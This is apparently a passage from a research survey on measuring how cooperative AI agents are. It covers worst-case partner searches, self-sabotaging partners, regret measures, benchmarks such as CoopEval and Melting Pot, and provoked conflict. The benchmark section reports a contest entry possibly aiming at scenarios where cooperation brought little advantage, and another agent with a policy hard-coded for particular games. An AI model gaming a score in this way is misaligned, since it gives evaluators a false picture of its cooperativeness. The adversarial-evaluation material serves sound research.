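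With only two players, this rule makes joint welfare equal to the evaluated agent's own payoff, so always defect again ranks as the worst partner. But a partner that always defects in the three-round game need not be malicious. Against an agent that always cooperates, defecting in every round earns the partner 15, its best possible result, so a merely selfish partner would do the same. Leaving out the partner's payoff discards everything that the agent's cooperation produced.

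In larger groups the rule yields a measure of its own. Moscibroda and colleagues compare the worst equilibrium with the lowest cost that the players could reach by collaborating fully. Here an equilibrium is a situation in which no selfish player can lower the cost it expects by changing its own choice, given what it knows about the malicious players. For $b$ malicious players, the comparison is

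$$PoB(b) = \max_I \frac{\text{Cost}_{BNE}(I,b)}{\text{Cost}_{OPT}(I)}, \qquad PoM(b) = \frac{PoB(b)}{PoB(0)}$$

where $I$ ranges over instances of the game, $\text{Cost}_{BNE}$ is the selfish players' total cost in the worst equilibrium and $\text{Cost}_{OPT}$ is the collaborative optimum. $PoB(0)$ is the price of anarchy, the loss that selfishness causes without any malice. $PoM(b)$, the price of malice, shows how much the malicious players add to it. A value of 2 means that they double the ratio.

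One example is a network of computers whose owners decide whether to install anti-virus software. Installing costs 1. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads to every unprotected one it can reach through unprotected neighbours, and each infection costs $L$. Malicious owners claim to have installed the software but have not.

In a small grid built the way Moscibroda and colleagues build theirs, one liar can raise the total cost to the honest owners. The grid has 20 computers in four columns of five, each connected to its neighbours. An infection costs 4 and installing the software costs 1. If the second and fourth columns install it and the others do not, each unprotected computer is in a cluster of five, so its chance of infection is 5/20 and its expected cost is 1. Everyone then has the same expected cost, and nobody gains by switching. If one owner in the second column only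 claims to have installed the software, that owner's computer joins the two unprotected columns into a cluster of 11, and each of the ten honest owners in it faces an expected cost of 2.2. The total expected cost to the 19 honest owners rises from 19 to 31.

The result changes if the owners know that there is one liar but not where, and each prepares for the worst case. There is now an equilibrium in which the middle computer of each unprotected column is protected too, which leaves four unprotected pairs. The liar can join at most two of these pairs, and the honest owners pay at most 16.6 in total, less than the 19 they paid when there was no liar.

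Selfish owners protect themselves too little because they ignore the benefit to their neighbours, and fear makes them protect themselves more. Moscibroda and colleagues call this effect the Fear Factor. They prove that on grids it can't reduce the total cost by more than a factor of $48/\sqrt{\pi}$, about 27, and nothing suggests that real gains come near this limit. When selfish players do not know about the malicious ones, the price of malice grows roughly as $1 + b^2/L + b^3/(sL)$ for small $b$, where $s$ is the number of selfish players.

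The improvement also occurs in some games where players share resources and each has some probability of being malicious. Gairing's *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (2008) shows that malicious players in these games lower the social cost of the worst equilibrium. *The Effect of Malice on the Social Optimum* (2009) describes an earlier measure of malice's effect, the harm to the remaining selfish players per unit of malicious traffic, which is negative in some networks and large in others. The paper itself measures how far malice worsens the best achievable result instead of the equilibrium, and finds no upper limit for congestion games in general.

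These results mean that, in tests of AI agents, a steady or rising total after a hostile partner joins is weak evidence of cooperativeness, because the agents may only have become cautious. An evaluator should therefore record what the agents knew about the hostile partner. In the grid, the cost was either 31 or 16.6 depending only on that knowledge.

### Partners with a different idea of welfare

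A partner can bring the joint result close to its minimum without being hostile. Stastny and colleagues illustrate this with two players who each choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach they get 4 and 1, if both choose Stravinsky they get 2 each, and if they choose differently they get nothing. Bach gives the higher total, 5 against 4, while Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more, 2 against 1. The product of the payoffs is 4 either way, but a coin toss that both can see raises it to 4.5, with average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. If one player insists on Bach to maximise the total and the other insists on Stravinsky to help the worse-off player, each follows a reasonable principle, but both get nothing.

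Stastny and colleagues then trained agents on a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. The players must act together to pick up some coins, and these shared coins favour one player. Each player can also collect coins of its own colour by itself. Always taking the shared coins gives the highest total reward. A second welfare function subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards, so it favours letting the disadvantaged player take some coins of its own. Some agents learned to maximise the total reward and others the second function. A score of 1 meant that a pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two standards.

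Two agents trained on the sum of both players' payoffs scored 0.82 together, and two trained on the inequality-averse measure scored 0.95. A mixed pair scored 0.12 in one assignment of roles and 0.92 with the roles swapped, so disagreement alone doesn't cause failure, and it matters which player holds which view. The agents play a version of tit-for-tat that punishes defection, and they sometimes treated a move that served the other welfare function as defection.

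Agents that could switch between both welfare functions did much better, scoring between 0.69 and 0.85 with partners trained on the sum and between 0.91 and 0.95 with inequality-averse ones. But a flexible agent ends up adopting the welfare function of any partner that does not switch. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off between cooperating with more partners and avoiding exploitation as fundamental. Differences in welfare functions also complicate a search for the worst joint partner, because the search may find a well-meaning agent that differs from the evaluated one only in its idea of a fair split.

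### What benchmarks score

*Melting Pot 2.0* uses the evaluated players' average return as its main score rather than the total for all players, which is always zero in the suite's zero-sum games. As a secondary measure, it proposes the average return of the background players, to see whether the arrival of the evaluated agents made them worse off. It also suggests checking how equally any gain or harm falls among them, because effects on the background players may indicate how such agents would affect people. An evaluator who reports both averages can calculate the total and see which group gained or lost.

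The main score proved a poor guide to cooperation in a contest built on Melting Pot, where 23 teams submitted agents for 51 unseen test scenarios. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used the results to estimate each entry's social abilities, such as following conventions. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that did not require these abilities, and some lower-scoring agents appeared more cooperative. The winner used a policy hard-coded for particular games. Tešić and colleagues suspect that at least one top team may have aimed at scenarios where cooperation brought little advantage. They infer this from a statistical model, but the score does reward such a strategy.

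Mukobi and colleagues changed the rules of Diplomacy so that the players' joint outcome could vary. Each year a player earns welfare points equal to the number of supply centres (key territories) it holds minus its number of military units. The game ends after a fixed number of years and nobody wins outright, so all seven players can gain by disarming. For each language model, the paper reports Nash welfare when the model plays all seven seats, and exploitability, estimated from how much one or two specially built exploiters gain by replacing copies of the model.

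The exploiters played like GPT-4 until the other players had disarmed enough or three game years had passed. They then switched to a program trained on ordinary Diplomacy and seized territory, before disarming to collect points. Even a single exploiter profited. The models were, in the paper's words, "extremely dovish and credulous", and kept attributing peaceful motives to players that were attacking them. GPT-4 had the highest Nash welfare, while many other models did no better than random play. The finding is mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023 and the researchers ran only five games per condition and one per set of exploiters.

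Nash welfare and exploitability are both useful, but neither measures worst-case joint welfare. Nash welfare measures joint welfare when the agent plays with friendly copies of itself. Exploitability involves a hostile partner, but it measures that partner's gain, not the group's loss. Two exploiters scored lower than one because they had to share the territory and the measure uses the score of the less successful one.

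Smith and colleagues scored the Concordia contest by the share of cooperators instead of by payoffs, to avoid comparing one player's welfare with another's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average agent scored 0.426. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline designed to act rationally. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

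All 25 teams had to build on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the scores do not show what stronger models can do. Some participants also reported much better results on the practice scenarios, a sign of overfitting. The measure depends on the organisers being able to label cooperative behaviour in advance. That is fairly easy in a strike scenario but much harder in Bach and Stravinsky, where both choices are cooperative by some standard. Counting cooperators also does not show how much anyone gained.

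*CoopEval* scores each model's own payoff, averaged over every combination of the tested models. It rescales the payoffs so that 0 is what a player gets when everyone defects and 1 is what it gets when everyone cooperates. Six models released in 2024 and 2025 play four social dilemmas, with or without an added mechanism meant to make cooperation worthwhile. In one mechanism, the same players meet repeatedly. In another, they meet new partners whose record they can see. A third lets players hand their decision to a mediator whose plan is public, and a fourth lets them agree on payments that depend on what each does.

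| Mechanism | Average of the six models | Highest model | Lowest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.143 | −0.132 |
| Repeated play | 0.587 | 0.650 | 0.496 |
| Reputation (partner's own record) | 0.321 | 0.399 | 0.200 |
| Reputation (with earlier partners' records) | 0.227 | 0.315 | 0.089 |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 0.868 | 0.243 |
| Contracts with payments | 0.801 | 1.138 | 0.450 |

Without a mechanism, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games while the others defected. It scored −0.132, which means that it earned less than it would have if everyone had defected. The study also simulated a society in which users gradually move to the models that earn most. Without a mechanism, average welfare fell from 0.072 to 0.021 as the exploitable models disappeared. With repeated play, mediators or contracts, it rose to 0.99 or more. The rules under which the agents meet therefore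 strongly affect how much selection for own payoff damages joint welfare.

All these scores are either averages over partners or come from partners the organisers selected in advance. None of the four benchmarks searches for the partner that makes the joint result worst.

### Transfers that the total leaves out

A payment from one player to another does not change the sum of their scores, so the sum can hide large differences between players. In *CoopEval*, contract payments add up to zero by design, and the total depends only on what the players did in the game. Contracts produced the best average of any mechanism, 0.801. But the version of Gemini 3 Flash that answered without reasoning first averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.557. *CoopEval* describes Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting. Claude's figure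 has a wide margin of error (0.289), so the size of the gap is uncertain.

An agent that lets itself be robbed can even achieve a perfect worst-case score. Suppose a supply contract is worth 100 to the bicycle maker and the brake supplier together, and the supplier's agent makes one final offer. One version of the bicycle maker's agent accepts anything. Another refuses any offer below 40. If the supplier offers 1, the agent that accepts anything signs and the total is 100, the maximum, while the agent that refuses leaves both sides with nothing. Over all partners that make an offer, the worst-case joint welfare is 100 for the first agent and 0 for the second. (A partner that refuses every deal would bring both agents to zero, which is a problem of sabotage.)

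The agent that refuses deserves its low score, because its refusal destroys 100 of value. But the bicycle maker would be unlikely to choose the agent that accepts anything, and a supplier that knew about that agent would always offer 1. Scoring by the product of the two payoffs instead of their total helps only partly. A split of 1 and 99 has a product of 99, against 2,500 for an equal split, so the agent that accepts anything no longer scores perfectly, but it still ranks above the agent that refuses, whose product is zero. No measure based only on the outcome of this one deal can credit a refusal for discouraging bad offers in later ones, which is the issue that extortion raises. Evaluators already need both payoffs to compute the total, so they can at least report them next to it to make the transfer visible.

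## Partners that wreck the game, and which partners should count

If the brake supplier's agent refuses every contract, the bicycle maker gets nothing, however well its own agent negotiates. An evaluator who searches all possible partners for the worst one will always pick this agent, and so will give skilled and unskilled negotiators the same score. The refusing agent earns nothing for the supplier either, so few real suppliers would use it.

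In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call it self-sabotage when a partner acts against its own incentive in the game because the search rewards it for something else, such as lowering the agent's payoff.

### One score for every agent

One of their examples is a small mixed-motive game with a wrecking move. The agent chooses A or B, and the partner simultaneously chooses C, D or E. Each cell gives the agent's payoff first.

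| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Agent plays B | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | −1, −1 |

A partner that tries to minimise the agent's payoff plays E. The agent then gets −1 whether it plays A, B or any mixture of the two, so every agent gets the same score on the test. Training against this partner is also useless, because nothing the agent learns can raise its payoff. The partner also gets less from E than from C or D, whatever the agent does.

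This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because whatever hurts the agent helps the partner. That is why the attackers that beat Go programs and simulated robots needed no limit on their behaviour.

### Partners that make sense with somebody

Lauffer and colleagues keep the search for a bad partner but limit where it may look. A partner is admissible only if its strategy is a best response to at least one strategy that the other player might use:

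$$P_{BR} = \{\, p \in P : \; p \in \arg\max_{p'} \, u_p(a',p') \ \text{ for some } a' \,\}$$

The strategy $a'$ need not be the one that the evaluated agent uses. In the game above, C is the best response to A, and D is the best response to B, but E is never a best response. The worst partner for an agent that always plays A is now one that plays D, which gives the agent 0. The worst partner for an agent that always plays B plays C, which gives the agent 1. An agent that plays A a quarter of the time and B otherwise gets 1.5 with either partner, the highest guarantee possible. All three agents scored −1 when the partner could also play E.

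In a zero-sum game the limit changes nothing, because the worst partner for an agent is already a best response to that agent.

In larger games nobody can list every strategy and check the condition, so Lauffer and colleagues build it into the way the partner learns. They add a helper, which they call a manipulator, and proceed as follows:

1. The partner plays a copy of the game with the manipulator and learns only to maximise its own reward there. Whatever it learns is therefore a response to somebody.
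2. The manipulator adjusts its own play in that copy so that the habits the partner picks up will hurt the evaluated agent. It does this by calculating how its play will change the partner's next learning steps, a technique called opponent shaping.
3. The partner meets the evaluated agent in the real game, and the agent's payoff there shows which way to adjust the manipulator next.
4. After training, the evaluator discards the manipulator and keeps the partner.

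A manipulator could also succeed just by leaving the partner so unfamiliar with the evaluated agent that the two fail. To prevent this, the partner does a small part of its training with that agent.

Lauffer and colleagues tested the method on a game in which two players collect red or green coins and both earn 1 when their coins match. They hid each player's position from the other so the agents could not simply react to what their partner did. They then attacked seven agents that had learned the game in different ways. In the table, "restricted" means a training partner that follows the best-response limit.

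| How the agent trained | Reward in training | Unrestricted attack | Restricted attack, lowest payoff | Restricted attack, highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With its own copies | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| With a payoff-lowering partner | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, restricted | 0.65 | 0.0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| With a regret-raising partner | 0.13 | 0.0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| The same, restricted | 0.93 | 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
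| In a group that seeks diversity | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, restricted | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

The unrestricted attacker collected no coins, so every agent scored 0.0. Under the restricted attacks, the agents' scores differed. The two agents that still scored zero had already failed in training because their training partners had sabotaged the game.

The two restricted attacks gave very different scores for some agents. The agent that trained with its own copies scored 0.96 against the attacker that tried to lower its payoff, but 0.16 against the attacker that tried to raise its regret. Both attackers had to follow the same limit, so the payoff search should have been able to find a partner that held the agent to 0.16 or lower, but it didn't. An evaluator who ran only that search would have ranked this agent among the most robust of the seven, when it was one of the weakest.

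In a cooperative cooking game, an agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored only 4.6 with a restricted attacker. The agent had learned that the two cooks move around each other clockwise. The attacker moved anticlockwise, and each waited for the other to get out of the way. Moving anticlockwise is a reasonable way to play, and a cook with the same habit would have worked well with the attacker. The low score therefore reveals a weakness in the agent, and a partner that refused to cook would not have exposed it.

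Self-sabotage can also mislead an evaluator who wants a varied set of partners instead of the worst one. A common method is to train agents to do well with their own copies and badly with each other, on the theory that their styles must then differ. In the same kitchen, agents from one such method scored 240 with their copies and 1.25 with each other. Lauffer and colleagues found that the agents were standing in front of the plate dispenser to block each other. With the best-response limit in place, agents scored 240 both with their copies and with each other, because the kitchen allowed hardly any real difference in style.

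Lauffer and colleagues' diversity training ran about three times slower with manipulators and needed large amounts of play to stabilise the learning. They also have no formal guarantee that the partners they train are best responses to any agent.

### Regret and what it costs

The highest-regret column in the table reflects a different way to avoid hopeless partners. Regret compares the agent with the best that anyone could have done with the same partner:

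$$r(a,p) = \max_{a'} u_a(a',p) - u_a(a,p)$$

An evaluator who looks for the partner with the highest regret has no reason to choose one that always plays E. The agent gets −1 with that partner, which is the best possible payoff, so its regret is zero. Villin and colleagues explain that this method excludes impossible partners because no agent could have done better with them.

Changing the target also changes which agent looks best. In the game above, an agent that always plays A has a regret of 2 when the partner plays D, and an agent that always plays B has a regret of 2 when the partner plays C. Playing A one time in four, which gave the best guaranteed payoff, has a worst-case regret of 1.5. An even mixture of A and B lowers the worst-case regret to 1, but it guarantees a payoff of only 1 instead of 1.5.

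Computing the term $\max_{a'} u_a(a',p)$ takes a lot of computation because it requires a best response to every partner. In their cooking experiments, Villin and colleagues approximated each best response with a further 10 million training steps. Ten partners would take 100 million steps, while the limit for training an agent was 40 million. If the approximation is worse than the true best response, the estimated regret is too low, and the search may miss a partner that matters.

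Wreckers that cause high regret are a harder problem. Suppose the supplier's agent offers excellent terms to any agent that opens with a particular phrase, and walks out on everyone else. An agent that doesn't know the phrase gets nothing when it could have done very well, so its regret is very high. The best-response limit doesn't exclude this partner either, because it is a best response to an agent that always uses the phrase. With that agent, it never has to walk out. Researchers call such a signal a handshake.

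Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, deal with this in two steps. Their games give all players the same reward, and their cooperative regret is the difference between what the partner earns with its best teammate and what it earns with the evaluated agent. They first add a bonus, with weight $\lambda$, for what the partner achieves with its best teammate. They prove that a partner trained this way is competent to a known degree:

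$$V_{\text{best}}(p) \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}\,R^{\max} + \frac{1}{\lambda+1}\,R^{\min}$$

Here $V_{\text{best}}(p)$ is the return of the partner with its best teammate, $R^{\max}$ is the highest of these returns across partners, and $R^{\min}$ is the lowest return a partner can force on the evaluated agent. If $R^{\max}$ is 100 and $R^{\min}$ is 0, a weight of 1 guarantees a return of at least 50 and a weight of 3 guarantees at least 75.

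This still admits the supplier with the secret phrase, because it is highly competent with the right teammate. Wang and colleagues therefore measure regret and competence from all the situations encountered in training, including those that arise only with the evaluated agent. A partner that quits when paired with an unfamiliar agent then loses its bonus in those situations.

The test used a five-round game in which players earn 1 for matching choices and 0 for different ones. Another move costs both players 1 and ends the game. When regret was measured only from the start of the game, the trained partner almost always chose this wrecking move in more than a third of the 341 possible situations. With the revised measure, the probability of that move was close to zero in every situation.

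Wang and colleagues then used these partners to train agents for five kitchens and a foraging game, and tested the agents with 9 to 13 unfamiliar teammates in each. Their agents had the highest average score in five of the six games. In the sixth, agents trained with payoff-minimising partners did best. The two cooks in that kitchen work in separate halves and can each make soup alone, so an obstructive partner can't do much damage. Where the players had to cooperate to earn anything, payoff-minimising training did worse than every other method compared.

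Wang and colleagues' requirement is neither stricter nor looser than that of Lauffer and colleagues. A best response to some partner can still wreck situations that never arise with that partner, and a competent partner need not be a best response to anyone. The requirement can also count against partners that an agent may meet in practice. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef that shuts down for safety if anyone comes too close in a narrow corridor. After the shutdown nobody can serve a meal, so the robot fails the test of competence in that situation. A robot that learned to shut down to raise the agent's regret would look the same, so they define sabotage by the partner's objective, not its behaviour.

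### Partners from a model, and regret on the partner's behalf

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, restrict the adversary to partners that a generative model can produce. They train the model on records of simulated players cooperating in a kitchen, then freeze it. The adversary can only choose the code that the model turns into a partner, so it can't invent behaviour that the model hasn't learned. To avoid computing best responses, they use the partner's score when playing with a copy of itself in place of the best possible score.

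That shortcut can overlook useful partners. A cook that only washes dishes scores nothing when paired with a copy of itself, because nobody makes the soup, but a teammate who cooks could score well with it. By this measure the regret is zero or less, so the search would not favor the dishwasher.

Even with a cooperative source of partners, the adversary still needed a good objective. When Chaudhary and colleagues had the adversary minimise the score instead of maximising regret, it kept choosing from a small range of low-scoring partners, including one that stood still in a corner. Agents trained this way did worse than those trained on regret.

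The full method was also tested with 40 people, who each played six rounds with a different agent each time. Its agent scored 38 per cent higher than the best earlier method in the more complex of two kitchens, but there was no significant difference in the other. This is the best evidence in this group of studies that a limited search helps with human partners, though it comes from one game and measures how useful the partners are for training, not for testing.

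In all these versions, regret measures what the agent's side lost. Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, measure the partner's loss instead, and call it altruistic regret:

$$R^{\text{alt}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u_p(\sigma^*) - u_p(a_t,p_t) \right]$$

The standard of comparison, $\sigma^*$, is a Nash equilibrium of the single round such that no other equilibrium is better for both players. If several equilibria qualify, $\sigma^*$ is the one that gives the partner the lowest payoff. The agent has low altruistic regret if the partner does about as well as it would in that equilibrium.

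The standard is very low in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round and pays the partner 1, so the standard for three rounds is 3. An agent that always defects gives a self-interested partner exactly 3 and so has no altruistic regret, although both players could have earned 12. The measure suits tasks in which the good outcomes are already equilibria, such as agreeing on how to divide work.

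Çelikok and colleagues also set two conditions for which partners should count. A partner must do nearly as well as it would have done with the best fixed move in hindsight, whatever the other player does. And any two members of the population must reach a good equilibrium together. The first condition excludes a partner that plays E, which would regret not playing C or D. Without this condition, they point out, partners might punish an outsider for the rest of the game after a single wrong move, like the supplier that walks out when it doesn't hear the phrase. They prove theorems and report no experiments.

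Barnett, Wantlin and Adams (2026), in *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*, also use a self-interested player for comparison, but they do so to define cooperation, which they contrast with the outcome that player would have brought about among the same other agents. Against a constant defector in the three-round game, an agent that always cooperates gets 0 where it could have had 3, so its regret is 3. A self-interested player would have left the defector with 3 points instead of 15. Comparing outcomes therefore captures the defector's 12-point gain as well as the agent's loss, which is all that regret measures.

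### When the worst payoff is the better target

Despite the trouble with wreckers, Villin and colleagues found that training for the worst payoff often beat training for the worst regret. In their cooking experiment, they first trained partners that varied in concern for others and aversion to risk. They assumed that at least two of the agent's strategies would give different results with each partner, so no partner could make the agent's choices irrelevant. The table compares the two methods with the training partners, new partners produced the same way, and the Melting Pot suite's own partners.

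| Test partners | Measure | Trained on worst payoff | Trained on worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| From training | Average payoff | 266.9 | 232.0 |
| | Worst payoff | 225.3 | 144.3 |
| | Worst regret | 266.0 | 230.7 |
| New, same procedure | Average payoff | 195.7 | 172.2 |
| | Worst payoff | 66.0 | 65.1 |
| | Worst regret | 266.4 | 248.2 |
| Melting Pot | Average payoff | 273.8 | 206.8 |
| | Worst payoff | 224.9 | 148.7 |
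| | Worst regret | 118.0 | 187.1 |

The agent trained on payoff had the higher average with all three groups of partners. The agent trained on regret had the lower worst regret with the training partners and the new partners. Its advantage with the training partners was 35.3, more than either agent's reported error (7.9 and 28.2). With the new partners it was 18.2, less than the regret agent's own error of 28.4. With the Melting Pot partners, the agent trained on payoff also had the lower worst regret. Villin and colleagues suspect that their estimates of the best responses were too rough, which would have steered the regret method towards the wrong partners.

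Their assumption about the partners is weaker than it sounds. A partner with whom every agent earns between 0 and 0.1 satisfies it, but would be nearly as useless for a test as one with whom every agent earns 0. The experiment probably avoided this problem because its partners had learned to cook. Together with the inactive partner in the corner and the kitchen with two separate halves, the result suggests that payoff is a good target when no partner in the set wrecks the game or when the agent can manage without help. An evaluator who knows that none of the partners wreck the game doesn't need to compute regret.

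### The same limits in the three-round game

All these experiments gave both players the same reward, except for the small matrix games and the prisoner's dilemma of Villin and colleagues. When players share a reward, a partner that hurts the agent always hurts itself, so self-sabotage is easy to define. In a mixed-motive game, a partner can gain from hurting the agent, so limits on self-sabotage rule out fewer harmful partners.

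In the three-round prisoner's dilemma, the best-response limit still allows a partner that always defects, because defecting is the best response to an agent that always defects and to one that always cooperates. The limit therefore doesn't change the worst case for the agent's own payoff or for the joint total. Lauffer and colleagues report the same for chicken, where both players do terribly if neither gives way. Their attacker refused to give way with or without the limit.

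An unrestricted search can also be informative, as it is in the prisoner's dilemma. The agent's choices still matter against the constant defector, and the three strategies get different scores. The search fails only where a partner can make every strategy score the same.

Tit-for-tat still does worse than always defect when we switch to worst-case regret. One possible partner cooperates in round one and then does the opposite of the agent's first move, which punishes agents that start by cooperating and rewards agents that start by defecting. With this partner, always cooperate gets 4, tit-for-tat gets 5, and always defect gets 15. The regrets of always cooperate and tit-for-tat are therefore 11 and 10, the most that any partner can cause for these strategies. Always defect has a worst-case regret of 7, which occurs with a partner that defects in round one and then repeats the agent's first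 move. Always defect earns 3 with that partner, while cooperating once and then defecting would earn 10.

The partner that punishes cooperation satisfies the best-response limit, perverse as it looks, because it is the best reply to an agent that cooperates in round one and keeps cooperating if the partner did too. With that agent it earns 4, 5 and 5, and its odd treatment of defectors never comes up. The requirement of competence in every situation would count against it, because after a cooperative first move no agent can get more than 1 in each remaining round. But that requirement would count equally against the constant defector, which is an ordinary strategy. It would also force the evaluator to decide whose return measures competence, because the agent can get at most 3 from a constant defector, while the defector can earn as much as 15.

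A much tighter limit is to admit only partners that maximise their own payoff against the evaluated agent itself.

| Agent's strategy | What the partner does | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defects throughout | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates twice, then defects | 8 | 13 | 21 |
| Always cooperate | Defects throughout | 0 | 15 | 15 |

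Tit-for-tat now comes first on both measures. When all partners were admissible, it came second on both, behind always defect on the agent's own payoff and behind always cooperate on the joint total. So the choice of admissible partners can matter as much as the choice of target.

These numbers are forecasts for a well-informed, selfish partner, not guarantees. A partner that mistakes tit-for-tat for an agent that always cooperates will defect throughout, so the agent's payoff falls to 2 and the total falls to 9.

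### Partners that want the game to fail

Excluding wreckers makes sense if nobody would want to wreck the game, but a rival brake maker might join the talks with the bicycle maker only to drag them out until they collapse, so that the contract goes to its own customer's competitor or to nobody. Lauffer and colleagues define self-sabotage by the payoffs of the game under study. The rival acts against its interest in that game to serve its interest in a larger one that the evaluator hasn't written down.

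Hirota (2025), in *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility*, gives a formal account of such a motive. A thief or a saboteur in the usual models of security wants to take or destroy something in particular. Hirota's "suppressive adversary" gains from the difference between what others could have achieved by cooperating and what they did achieve:

$$u_D = U_{\text{ideal}} - U_{\text{actual}}$$

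In the three-round game the ideal total is 24. A partner with this motive and a free choice of strategy would defect throughout, collecting 18 against always defect, 15 against tit-for-tat and 9 against always cooperate. As long as the ideal total is fixed, the adversary ranks outcomes in the same order as an evaluator searching for the worst joint result. An unrestricted search for that result therefore simulates somebody with this motive and is not just a mistake in the set-up. Hirota's adversary is an outsider who influences the players, and the paper presents it as an idealised type, not a description of any real organisation. The paper defines the motive precisely but gives no evidence of how common it is.

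An evaluator could try to admit such partners by including their motive in their payoffs and keeping the best-response limit. In the game with the moves A to E, this allows E again, and every agent scores −1 again. The limit then excludes nothing that matters, but without the new payoffs it excludes the real wrecker. The same problem arises with partners that are faulty, hijacked by an attacker, or acting out of spite.

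The difficulty lies partly in the game, which gives the agent no way to respond to a wrecker. Suppose the two play it five times, and the agent may leave after any round and get 0 for the rest. Against a partner that always plays E, an agent that stays to the end gets −5, while one that leaves after the first round gets −1. One that never starts gets 0, but also gives up whatever a willing partner would have offered. The unrestricted search can now distinguish agents by how quickly they leave a wrecker, which is useful to measure. The bicycle maker's agent can also break off talks, ask for a deposit or turn to another supplier, and a test against wreckers needs to include such options.

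In Hirota's model, the adversary may preserve cooperation for a while because a later collapse will destroy more. Suppose a collapse today is worth 6 to the adversary and a collapse next period is worth 10, which it discounts to 9. If keeping the opportunity open reduces its payoff by 1, waiting is worth 8, so the adversary waits and behaves like a good partner in the meantime. A test that ends after a few rounds will not expose an agent to the collapse, and a set that admits only partners who cooperate in every situation excludes this adversary.

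## The partner that provokes conflict

A partner can destroy value by itself, but it can also provoke the evaluated agent into destroying value. If the brake supplier's agent issues an ultimatum and the bicycle maker's agent responds by cancelling a standing order, both companies lose, and each has done part of the damage. An evaluator can test how easily an agent gets into such fights by searching for the partner with which it ends up in the worst one.

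### Outcomes that both players could improve

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as an outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one player could do better without another doing worse. Wars and lawsuits usually fit this definition, because both sides would have been better off reaching the same result without fighting. The definition also covers cases without hostility, such as overfishing a shared lake. Hammond and colleagues describe a benchmark in which groups of language-model agents shared fish stocks, pastures and the right to pollute. The best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases.

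In the three-round prisoner's dilemma, two constant defectors are in conflict because each gets 3 when both could have had 12. If an agent always cooperates with a constant defector, the agent gets 0 and the defector gets 15. The defector exploits the agent, but they aren't in conflict, because no other outcome gives the defector as much.

Conflict also differs from low joint welfare. Suppose tit-for-tat meets a partner that defects once and then cooperates twice. Each gets 9, for a total of 18, and they are in conflict because they could have had 12 each. The exploited cooperator and its partner are not in conflict, even though their total is only 15.

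The definition sorts outcomes into two groups without showing how bad a conflict is. One simple measure is the most that both players could have gained at once:

$$c(a,p) = \max_{o} \; \min\{\, u_a(o) - u_a(a,p),\;\; u_p(o) - u_p(a,p) \,\}$$

Here $o$ ranges over all possible outcomes of the game. The measure is zero on the frontier and, like the joint total, assumes that a point is worth the same to both players. Checking the eight sequences of partner moves gives these results.

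| Agent's strategy | Partner sequences that end in conflict | Points each player forgoes in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 7 of 8 | 9 |
| Tit-for-tat | 6 of 8 | 6 |
| Always cooperate | 0 of 8 | 0 |

No partner can draw an agent that always cooperates into conflict. Each round pays either 4 to both players or 0 to the agent and 5 to its partner, and no mixture of other rounds would make one player better off without making the other worse off. An evaluator who scored agents only on avoiding conflict would therefore give the top score to an agent that any partner can exploit.

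The measure also doesn't show who started the conflict. When tit-for-tat plays the partner that defects first and then cooperates, each side forgoes 3 points. Each side also forgoes 3 points when the agent always defects and the partner cooperates twice before defecting, since they get 11 and 1 when they could have had 14 and 4. The partner defected first in the first pair, but the agent did in the second. Conflict is provoked here if the agent's first harmful move answers a harmful move or a threat by the partner. To tell provoked from unprovoked conflict, an evaluator needs the order of moves and a comparison with the same agent's behaviour towards a peaceful partner.

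### Four kinds of provoker

A search for the partner that causes the most conflict may find partners with different motives. A *threatener* wants a concession. For example, the brake supplier's agent might threaten to spread damaging rumours unless the bicycle maker pays more, but it would rather have the money. A *spiteful* player wants the harm itself, so a concession may not stop it. A *provocateur* wants the agent to retaliate. For example, a rival might hope that the bicycle maker's agent will respond to a provocation by breaking a contract and take the blame. A fourth kind of partner means no harm but has *another idea of fairness*, like the pairs in the experiments by Stastny and colleagues that disagreed about how to share coins and then punished each other.

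The same reply can be right for one of these partners and wrong for another. Retaliation may discourage a threatener, but it gives a provocateur the conflict it was trying to start, and a player with a different idea of fairness will probably see it as an unfair attack. Giving way does little harm with the last kind of partner but can lead to large losses with a threatener that comes back. The evaluated agent usually sees only the hostile move. An evaluator who reports that an agent got into conflict with its worst partner should therefore say which kind of partner it was, because the remedy depends on it.

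### Spite, vengefulness and punishment

Some agents are easily provoked into conflict. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite as a terminal preference (one held for its own sake) for frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions. Spite includes a general wish to harm others, hostility towards particular groups, and vengefulness, which is spite towards those who have done something wrong. Punitiveness is a tendency to penalize others for what they did, whatever the motive. The Cooperative AI Foundation uses punitiveness as its example of a propensity that can improve cooperation in one context and lead to conflict in another.

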